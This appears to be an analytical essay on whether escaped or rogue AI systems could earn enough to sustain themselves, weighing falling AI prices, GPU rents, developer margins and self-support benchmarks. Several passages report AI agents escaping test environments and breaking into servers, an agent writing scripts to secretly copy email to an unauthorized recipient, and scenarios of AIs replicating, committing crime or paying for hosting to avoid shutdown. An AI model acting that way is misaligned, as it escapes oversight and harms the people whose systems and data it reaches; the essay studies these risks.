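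Some criminal opportunities expire for reasons that have little to do with AI prices. Epoch AI researchers reported in October 2026 that they had used GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Such an attack works only on people who haven't updated, so the opportunity shrinks as the update spreads, but the next fix may create another.

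### Models that stay in the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, most of the activity came from an internal research prototype called IM1, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and there is no report that they took their own weights with them. But the incident is evidence that an unreleased model can reach the internet. If such a model did escape with its weights, it could start earning before anyone else was selling the same model.

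Safety precautions could lengthen that window. A developer that thinks a model is dangerous has good reason to delay its release, and more reason if the model escapes. Companies would then wait longer for an equal model, and work that only the escaped model could do would stay expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. If every laboratory waited longer between training a model and selling it, a copy that escaped in between would stay ahead of the models on the market for longer.

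A developer can shorten the rogue copy's window for earning money without releasing all of the model's abilities. It could sell a version that writes programs but refuses to break into computers. The price of programs would fall, and the rogue copy's advantage would last longer in crime than in lawful work. The developer could also keep the model on its own servers and use it to do paid work. But it might prefer to use its chips for research, or might not want to run the model at all while investigating an escape.

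An escaped model also has to avoid attention. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. If a model's weights were stolen, its developer would know roughly what the copy could do and could describe its habits to hosts and marketplaces. An AI that took on many jobs to make the most of its short lead would give them more chances to recognize it.

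### Firms that haven't started using AI

Even after companies can sell AI labor equal to a rogue AI's, clients may take years to buy it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed reports that the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, using the same Census survey, put the share using AI at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

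Older figures from the survey are lower, partly because the question's wording changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* charts the survey up to 9 August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms using AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. Firms' plans implied that 22 percent would be using it six months later. If the share kept rising by four points every six months, it would take a little over three and a half years to go from 21 percent to half of all firms.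 Adoption could speed up, but on that path many firms would still be without AI long after an open-weight model had caught up with the rogue AI.

These figures make the window look longer than it probably is, because prices depend on sellers as well as buyers. A bakery that has never used AI can still hire a freelancer who uses it to write a program in an afternoon, and if enough freelancers do this, the bakery pays less. A few sellers with AI could lower prices for many clients without it, so a window in remote work might close well before most firms use AI.

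The survey also counts a firm as a user if it has used AI in any function in the past two weeks, even if one employee only asked a chatbot to improve a letter. Such a firm might still pay people for most of its work, including work that AI could do, so the share of firms that buy AI labor instead of human labor is probably well below 21 percent.

Firms that avoid AI because they distrust it, or because nobody there knows how to use it, won't hire an anonymous AI agent either. To sell to them, a rogue AI would have to pose as a person or offer something finished, such as a small program the client can try before paying. Slow adoption could support that kind of income for years, but freelancers using legitimate AI, whether honest or not, can sell to the same clients.

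### A forecast for November 2026

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AIs get a good start. It branches off from *AI 2027*, another group's scenario about rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after somebody releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with cryptocurrency and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026.

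Seventy percent of them concentrate on earning money, by legal and illegal means, and spend most of it on more compute. Ånestrand says this group is the largest because people give many of these AIs money at the start and because an AI that pursues only income spreads more efficiently. Not all of the earners have aims of their own, and most send some of their income to the people or companies that launched them. Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any longer.

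If 1,000 AIs started on 1 June and multiplied only by reinvesting their earnings, they would have to grow by 23 percent a week to reach 100,000 by 1 November. That is far more than the roughly 8 percent in the earlier example of an AI that pays $1 an hour, earns $1.50 and doubles its numbers every 60 days. The scenario needs less growth from reinvestment because people keep launching new copies, but those people would be paying for the extra copies.

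A bigger difficulty is that these AIs run on open weights, so lawful companies can use the same model from the first day, and the leading laboratories in Ånestrand's story have better ones. The rogue AIs would therefore be no more capable than their competitors, and their lawful income would have to come from clients other sellers had not reached. Crime is a more believable source of income, and many of the AIs in the story turn to it.

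Prices also fall in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*. By August 2027, a little over a year after the first rogue AIs appear, remote work no longer pays for many people because AI systems outcompete them. The number of rogue AIs rises to about 1 million in early 2027, after a much better model leaks and replaces most of the older copies, but reaches only 1.7 million by the middle of the year. According to a reply in the timeline's discussion that appears to be Ånestrand's, the leaked model is too large for more than a few million copies to run at once.

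Nothing on public record by late November 2026 comes close to 100,000 rogue AIs. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote on 9 October that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical, if "perhaps nearby". On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies pointed to ordinary technical faults as the cause of failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, though some people had suspected AI.

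Skeptics quoted in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* add that the agents in the summer's incidents were pursuing goals that people had set. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an AI might go further and pay for its own hosting, so that its developer could no longer switch it off.

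Two cases look a little like Ånestrand's earners. One is Automaton, whose tagline is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," as quoted in COAI Research's *Position*. According to TBPN Digest (2026), its founder said in February 2026 that thousands of copies were contacting the code-hosting site GitHub. That is his own count, and a program can contact GitHub without earning anything. The other, described in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, is an agent that criminals launched to mine cryptocurrency and take over other people's AI services, while the victims paid for its computing.

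Judging by public evidence, Ånestrand's forecast for November 2026 was therefore wrong. Some rogue AIs could be hiding, but 70,000 of them trying to earn money would need clients, hosts and wallets, and people would probably have noticed many of them. The error is weak evidence that competition would keep rogue AIs poor, because there is no sign that any had escaped and tried to earn money. It is better evidence that escaping and staying free is harder than he expected.

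## How close the price of AI work is to the cost of computing

The competition argument is that the price of AI work falls until it equals the rent on the chips that do it. Data from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of how far this has gone, provided that the prices of tokens, tasks and GPU-hours are kept separate. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. A client wants a finished task, which may take thousands or millions of tokens. The seller of the tokens pays for computing by the GPU-hour.

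The price of a token, the price of a finished task and the cost of computing can move in different directions. If the price of a token falls by 40 percent in a year but the newer model uses three times as many tokens to write the same program, the program costs 80 percent more. If chips get cheaper and token prices stay the same, clients pay the same and developers keep a bigger margin.

### Tokens

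Epoch AI took scores that leading models had reached on six tests and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and got 33 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, got 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score followed a trend of falling 40-fold each year. For other scores the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and Epoch AI warns that the steepest falls came in the final year and may not last.

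Those numbers describe the cheap edge of the market, and they start when a score is new and only an expensive model can reach it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the price of ability changed across all the models on sale. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score for each model, calculated from 64 benchmarks, and fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

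where p is a model's price per token, θ is its ability, β is how much extra buyers pay for ability, and δ_t is the part of the price that depends only on the month t. When δ_t falls, the same ability costs less. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it fell by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. A 40 percent fall leaves 60 cents of every dollar, and a 40-fold fall leaves two and a half.

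Hardly any of the decline Zhu reports came from price cuts on existing models, whose prices fell by about 7 percent a year. Developers instead released better models at roughly the old prices, so half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the price of a given level of ability did not fall.

The measured fall in prices depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year when every model counted equally and 21-fold when heavily used models counted more. The sample is small and covers only one year, but it suggests that buyers move to the parts of the market where prices drop fastest. Du's (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* are closer to Zhu's main figure. They put the price half-life at 1.1 years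 for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means prices fall 47 and 36 percent a year.

### Tasks

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. To account for the extra tokens that newer models use, it multiplies the tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest posted price. The cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. The paper gives three reasons why this fall is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate: newer models write more, its data omit the earliest and perhaps fastest years, and its sample has almost ten times as many models per test.

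Their estimate for software, the work in the $120 example, is the least reliable because it rests on only 21 prices for 19 models. A forum post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, covers programming better, but only over a short period. On a test called Aider Polyglot, the cost of reaching a given level of accuracy halved every one to two and a half months, depending on how the author fitted the line. At that rate, the cost would fall at least 30-fold in a year.

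| Measured by | What they priced | Period | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reached a fixed score | To early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Du | Tokens, by market tier | 2020 to 2026 | 36% to 47% |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
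| Epoch AI | The cheapest way to reach a fixed level | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |

Epoch AI publicized the estimate in the last row in September 2026. Its researchers looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each date. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu relied on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. An earlier version of Zhu's paper claimed that the price per task had fallen, but the November 2026 version withdraws that claim. Zhu's work therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold estimate.

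If a program needs $6 of model use today, it would need $3.60 a year from now if prices fell 40 percent, which is Zhu's figure, and 60 cents if they fell 10-fold, the high end of Gundlach's. Either fall would hurt a rogue AI that kept running its original weights. The earlier example, in which the price of a program halved within a year, is within that range and closer to Zhu's more cautious figure.

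Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending. So work of a fixed difficulty quickly gets cheaper, while the hardest work AI can do at any given time costs more each year.

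### GPU-hours

Chip rents have risen, at least for the chips people want. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted rents for 17 kinds of chip at 75 providers. The median rent for the newest group more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, partly because the group's mix changed as several new chips reached the market after 2024. Rents for the middle group, which includes the H100, rose by about a fifth, and the oldest chips got cheaper.

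| Chip and type of price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest chips, median on-demand rent | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median on-demand rent | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
| Older chips, median on-demand rent | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |
| H100 at Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% |
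| H100 at Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% |
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | +114% |

The H100 prices at Lambda and Runpod come from IntuitionLabs, which checked providers' price lists in October 2026 and found that increases had reversed the declines of 2025. The index for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, comes from a post by the investor Tunguz, who noticed that its jumps tended to coincide with major model releases. Rents for the same chip differ a lot by source. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* puts the B200 at just under $5 in January 2026, twice the Ornn figure for early March. Spot, prepaid and on-demand rentals are different products, so the direction of prices is more reliable than any single figure.

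Demand is the most likely cause. In spring 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents and a rush for GPUs at cloud companies. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes both to simultaneous demand for chips from Anthropic's coding products, popular open-weight models and well-funded new laboratories. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 study that found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reports that Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029.

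Memory has also contributed to higher rents. The same rush pushed up memory prices, according to SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Power is a less likely cause. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building cost spread over five years, running costs are roughly a tenth of the total, so a higher electricity bill couldn't double the rent. A shortage of grid connections could still keep rents high by delaying new data centers, but none of these rental series separates that effect from the shortage of chips.

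This is what one would expect if companies were bidding for scarce chips, which would keep AI work expensive and send the money to chip owners. Any such bidding has not gone very far. Patel calculated that an H100 able to replace a software engineer should rent for about $28.50 an hour, but Lambda and Runpod listed it at $3.99 in October 2026. Either the chip can't replace an engineer yet or buyers haven't bid its rent up to its value. Zhu found no fall in token prices over seven months that included the spring when rents jumped, but that may be a coincidence, since a single seven-month period can't establish the cause.

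Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. If that is roughly right, ordinary AI work could become plentiful while the best models stayed scarce.

### What developers keep

A developer's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after it pays to serve its customers. If competition had already pushed the price of model use down to the cost of compute, that share would be close to zero.

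Anthropic's prices are far above its cost of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyzes the prospectus the company published in 2026 before selling shares. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, which left 85 percent of its revenue, up from 12 percent a year earlier. Customers therefore paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them, a markup of about 580 percent, compared with 150 percent in the invented example of a $15 charge for $6 of compute.

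The 85 percent leaves out several large costs. Marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude lower it to 66 percent. Free use of Claude cost up to $640 million more, and training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. In total, Anthropic spent 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute, and it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

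Someone deciding whether to invest in Anthropic should count the cost of training, because models go out of date so fast. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and calculates that counting half of research spending as a cost of sales would lower the gross margin to about 55.5 percent. The competition argument, however, concerns the cost of one more job, which requires no extra training. The 85 percent figure is therefore better for assessing that argument, and for assessing a rogue AI with stolen weights.

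Anthropic's margin also overstates the markup because the company secured much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and rents have risen since. Its accounts show what it agreed to pay for a GPU-hour, not the current rent. Suppose $6 of compute brings in $41, as it would at Anthropic's margin, but the same chips would rent today for $12. The markup over the current rent is then about 240 percent. The other $6 of profit is the kind of gain that any owner of cheaply bought chips makes during a shortage. Nobody outside the company knows how much of Anthropic's margin comes from such gains, but even a 240 percent markup would put the price well above the cost of computing.

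Estimates for OpenAI are lower and rougher. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) covers August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Its first version, reprinted in Cobazpost's *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), put revenue at $6.1 billion and the cost of compute for running the models at $3.2 billion, a margin of 48 percent. A March revision raised the compute estimate, so the margin is presumably somewhat lower. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* gives 33 percent for OpenAI and 40 percent for Anthropic.

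DeepSeek published one day's accounts for its models in March 2025. It valued its chips at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which made the day's cost $87,072. It calculated that it would have earned $562,027, a gross margin of about 85 percent, if every token had sold at the price of its R1 model. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because its other model was cheaper, it gave night-time discounts, and its website and app were free. Its method is still the most useful one for this question because it compares the price with what the chips would rent for.

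More recent estimates for Chinese developers are far lower. According to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026), the bank UBS estimates that their prices are often 10 to 20 percent of foreign ones and that they keep gross margins of 20 to 40 percent, which is a markup of 25 to 67 percent over cost. At those prices, a rogue AI whose costs were two thirds higher than a company's would at best break even.

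### Whether competition is narrowing the margins

Competition seems to have narrowed margins in 2024 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues used the price of open-weight models as a stand-in for cost, and attributed any faster fall in the price of closed models partly to thinner margins. Closed models' prices did fall slightly faster. In one middle range of ability, they dropped suddenly while open-weight prices did not, which the researchers took as a sign of competition.

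Anthropic's gross margin grew faster in 2026 than the company had hoped. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that the company's margin was minus 94 percent in 2024 and that it expected to reach 77 percent by 2028. It passed that level in the first half of 2026, if it measured the margin the same way both times. In September it cut the cost of typical tasks by about 40 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, but said it had kept its margins.

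Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, describes Chinese models as competitive in ability and much cheaper. But Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) describes a split, with Chinese laboratories cutting prices and American ones selling premium models.

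The shortage of compute partly explains why the premium lasts. Anthropic says in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more than it had the compute to supply, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to lower its price. Anthropic also warns investors that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives. Revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth slowed partly because of stronger rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown may be an early sign of pressure on the premium, but it doesn't show that prices have fallen.

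So far, then, markups have lasted on the newest models even though older levels of ability have become cheaper.

### What people still charge

AI competes for jobs with people as well as with other AI, so the gap between its cost and the human price shows how far the price of a job could still drop. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared the cost of AI and human work on a range of tasks. The length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled about every three months, and this rate barely changed when the author counted only AI that cost a small share of the human price. For many tasks, then, AI already costs far less than people do. The author cautions that AI may mostly succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the savings look larger than they are.

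Studies of freelance websites show a clearer fall in demand for people than in their pay. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci et al., 2025) compared job advertisements on a large platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 percent relative to those for jobs needing manual skills. The ones that remained were more complex and paid more. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed individual freelancers on Upwork. People in the writing trades most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less.

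These effects are tiny compared with a fall from $120 to $6. The real effect may be larger, because clients who now get short texts from a chatbot stop posting those jobs. The jobs disappear from the platform instead of appearing at a lower price, and the average pay of the remaining jobs goes up. Both studies also cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less than it can now, so they are weak evidence about prices in 2026.

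### What would settle it

The data support one half of the competition argument, that the price of AI at a fixed level of ability falls over time. Researchers have found a decline in every measurement covering a year or more, ranging from a third a year to well over tenfold a year. Prices were flat in the first half of 2026, which is a reason for caution about the pace, and they could flatten again if chips remain scarce.

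Companies don't yet sell the best AI work for the cost of compute. Anthropic charges several times what it costs to serve its models, and its margin grew even as it gained more rivals. Chinese developers' prices are much closer to their costs, but probably still a quarter to two thirds higher. The formula p = αr therefore understates the price of the newest closed models, and fits older and open-weight models better.

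Anthropic's figures come from a period of acute shortage, so they can't show whether competition fails to reduce margins or competitors have just lacked the spare chips to reduce them. A better test will come when GPU rents stop rising and an open-weight model matches the closed models that bring in most of the revenue. If developers' margins then drop to the 20 to 40 percent that UBS estimates for China, the competition argument will look right about the kind of work those models do. If margins stay near 85 percent for a year in those conditions, the argument is missing something, perhaps that clients pay for trust and convenience. If Anthropic were publicly listed, it would have to report the figures needed for this test every quarter.

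Two other measurements would help. Zhu recommends counting how many tokens each model uses per task every month, which would show whether finished work is getting cheaper. Someone could also track what clients pay for the same small programs on a freelance site over several years, and how much compute an AI needs to write them. This would compare the price of a job directly with αr, and it would include the jobs where freelancers now write a $120 program with $6 of AI and keep the difference.

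## Whether agents can cover their own costs by working

Even if $6 of compute can produce a program that sells for $120, an AI supporting itself by working has to win the job, deliver something the client accepts, collect the money and cover the cost of the jobs it fails. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. Qu and colleagues say that few benchmarks measure revenue and costs together.

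### Finishing real freelance jobs

The best evidence on whether clients would accept an agent's work comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work and, after weeding out unsuitable ones and adding some from elsewhere, kept 240 projects. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. They include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs, games and sound effects. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200. All 240 were worth $143,991, or $600 each on average. (The paper gives an average of $633, which doesn't match its own total.)

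An agent succeeded only if its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would have accepted it. Three people judged each delivery, and the majority decided. The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or six projects worth $1,720. The judges found 46 percent of the agents' deliveries poor in quality and 36 percent incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The successes were mostly audio, images, reports and simple data visualizations.

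According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. Manus earned $1,720, but it would have spent $7,200 if it had used the full $30 on every project. To break even, it could have spent only about $7 per project. If it had known in advance which six projects it could complete, it would have spent at most $180 and made a profit of at least $1,540.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The center also built an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. If GPT-5.5 had used that judge to decide what to hand in, clients would have rejected about two thirds of its deliveries or more. The judge could also compare each delivery with the professional's version, which a working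 agent wouldn't have.

Scores have risen quickly since the launch. The last two columns of the table estimate an agent's earnings per attempt if each project it got right paid $287, as Manus's six did, or $600, the average for the whole set.

| Agent | Share of projects accepted | Spending cap per project | Earned per attempt at $287 | Earned per attempt at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $7 | $15 |
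| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $18 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $45 | $95 |

The three newer scores were the highest on Scale Labs' list in July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's first score, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished.

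At these caps, none of the agents would clearly have made money by attempting every project. But the center set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them, so the real costs were lower, and the newer agents may have been close to break-even at human prices. Part of the improvement came from spending more. The center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a GPU when the work needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work until it was good enough or the money ran out.

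The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or joining a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. An agent looking for work would also have to find a client, agree on what the client wanted and get paid.

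But the index may understate what an agent could earn by specializing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because their judging website couldn't display it easily, and programming is one of the things AI does best. The center also found that the agents' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. An agent could therefore look for jobs that take a person days but take the agent minutes, and charge close to the human price.

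### Running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Willison quotes instructions that told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Decoder reports that Andon Labs handled the physical stock.

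Claudius lost money. It sold goods below cost, gave discounts and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price. It was better at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialties. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" but thought most of its failures had clear remedies.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent software to track customers, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared, though Anthropic still saw a wide gap between capable and completely robust agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, people could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal mistakes.

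Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations during the same period, so it is hard to tell which change made the shop profitable. The shop could also make a profit without meeting the break-even condition, which would require Claudius to pay for its own model use and for the people who filled the machines. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's business sense can improve within months when people keep fixing its setup, but weak evidence that an agent could run a business without their help.

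In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson simulated a vending machine business, with a second AI agent doing the physical work. The same model could do well in one run and fail in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products competently in its best run, but in its shortest it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent an emergency complaint. A rogue AI that varied this much would need large reserves, because a single bad run could use up its savings.

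*AutoVend* (2026) simulates several vending machines and charges the agent for every refill visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, so an agent would be worth using only if it beat the program by more than the cost of its own compute. A rogue AI would therefore compete with ordinary software as well as with other AI.

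### Living on what they earn

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a real test of self-support, a trial that began in March 2026. The team let six agents, running on models from several developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, act on the open internet with no assigned task. Every use of the model reduced an agent's budget, and the agent stopped when the budget ran out. The software the team started from came with an instruction that agents not seek self-preservation or resources. In late April the team removed that instruction and described the agents as artificial life.

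No agent earned enough to keep going before the $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May the team kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. About 12 weeks into the trial, an agent called sami sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. It was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

Early in the trial, one agent spent most of its daily budget on staying awake. The team had set it to wake every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents even when it had nothing to do. Finding income was harder still. Websites required phone numbers and tests to prove that a visitor was human, and one marketplace for odd jobs turned out to be a scam. Masumori and colleagues attribute the difficulty to these barriers and to the agents' own limits, observing that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much weaker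 at finding problems worth solving.

The trial was small, and the agents weren't devoted to earning money; one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The team reported its own figures, but researchers have little reason to invent a failure. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that agents of early 2026 couldn't support themselves on the open internet without a clear plan for earning, and weaker evidence about agents that specialize in one kind of paid work.

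Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran a similar test in simulated worlds with six agents each. An agent used 3 units of energy a day to stay alive and 0.08 for every call to its model, and could earn 14 to 34 units by solving a cybersecurity task. In the 12 worlds of their main experiment, the agents earned 944 units by solving 62 tasks. They used about 1,470 units on 18,349 model calls and roughly another 2,370 on staying alive. Their earnings covered about a quarter of the total and weren't enough for the model calls alone.

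The tasks on offer each day were worth 70 units, while the daily charges for six agents totaled only 18, so the agents could have covered their charges with plenty left over by solving most of the tasks. They used nearly 300 calls per solved task, including some for campaigning for office and voting. The researchers made up the prices, so the result can't show whether real work pays enough, but it suggests that agents can waste a lot of compute even when running out would shut them down.

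*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) covers only the spending side. Its agent runs on a public blockchain, pays for every cycle and stops if its account falls too low. It has no way to earn the money, and a version that "earns its keep" is "not yet realised".

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) measured how well agents look after a client's money when they buy data online. It counts data fees and inference costs, and includes failed payment tasks at full cost, which is part of what Qu and colleagues asked for. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The payments were in cryptocurrency, so agents couldn't get the money back even if they noticed the mistake later.

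### Promoters' claims

Most of the more encouraging figures come from people who built the agents. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who said his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $1.19 an hour over the full week. MiniMax says its model can run for a dollar an hour, which would leave $32 for the week before any other expenses. An agent that rented a chip at $2.50 an hour would lose $220. If the claim is true, it shows that such income is possible, but a week is too short to tell whether readers and advertisers would keep paying for mass-produced posts.

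Another example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC headline called a crypto millionaire. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy largely because of jokes and online attention. An agent can get rich this way without selling any work, so cheap AI labor wouldn't directly reduce its income. But buyers must have heard of the agent, and a rogue AI in hiding would struggle to become famous. Running a thousand copies of a famous agent also wouldn't attract a thousand times the attention.

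The claim that thousands of copies of Automaton were running also came from the project's founder. The people who run an agent know what it earned, but they may be selling a product or a coin. Outsiders could check a wallet's payments on a public blockchain, but they would need to know who sent them, since a founder can pay his own agent. A convincing account would include the agent's compute bills and evidence that its customers were strangers.

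### What a rogue AI would lack

A rogue AI running the same model would probably earn less from lawful work than these agents did. Masumori and colleagues created their agents' accounts and repaired them when they broke, and Andon Labs moved Claudius's goods. The agents in the Remote Labor Index didn't have to find a client, win the job or collect payment. A rogue AI would have to do all of this alone while avoiding detection, and it might have to buy from the kind of anonymous sellers who ask for payment twice.

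That ceiling may not hold for a rogue AI. It might spend all its time on the most profitable work it could find instead of composing music. It could also commit crimes, which these trials don't test. And if it had stolen its model's weights, it would pay for compute but not the developer's markup.

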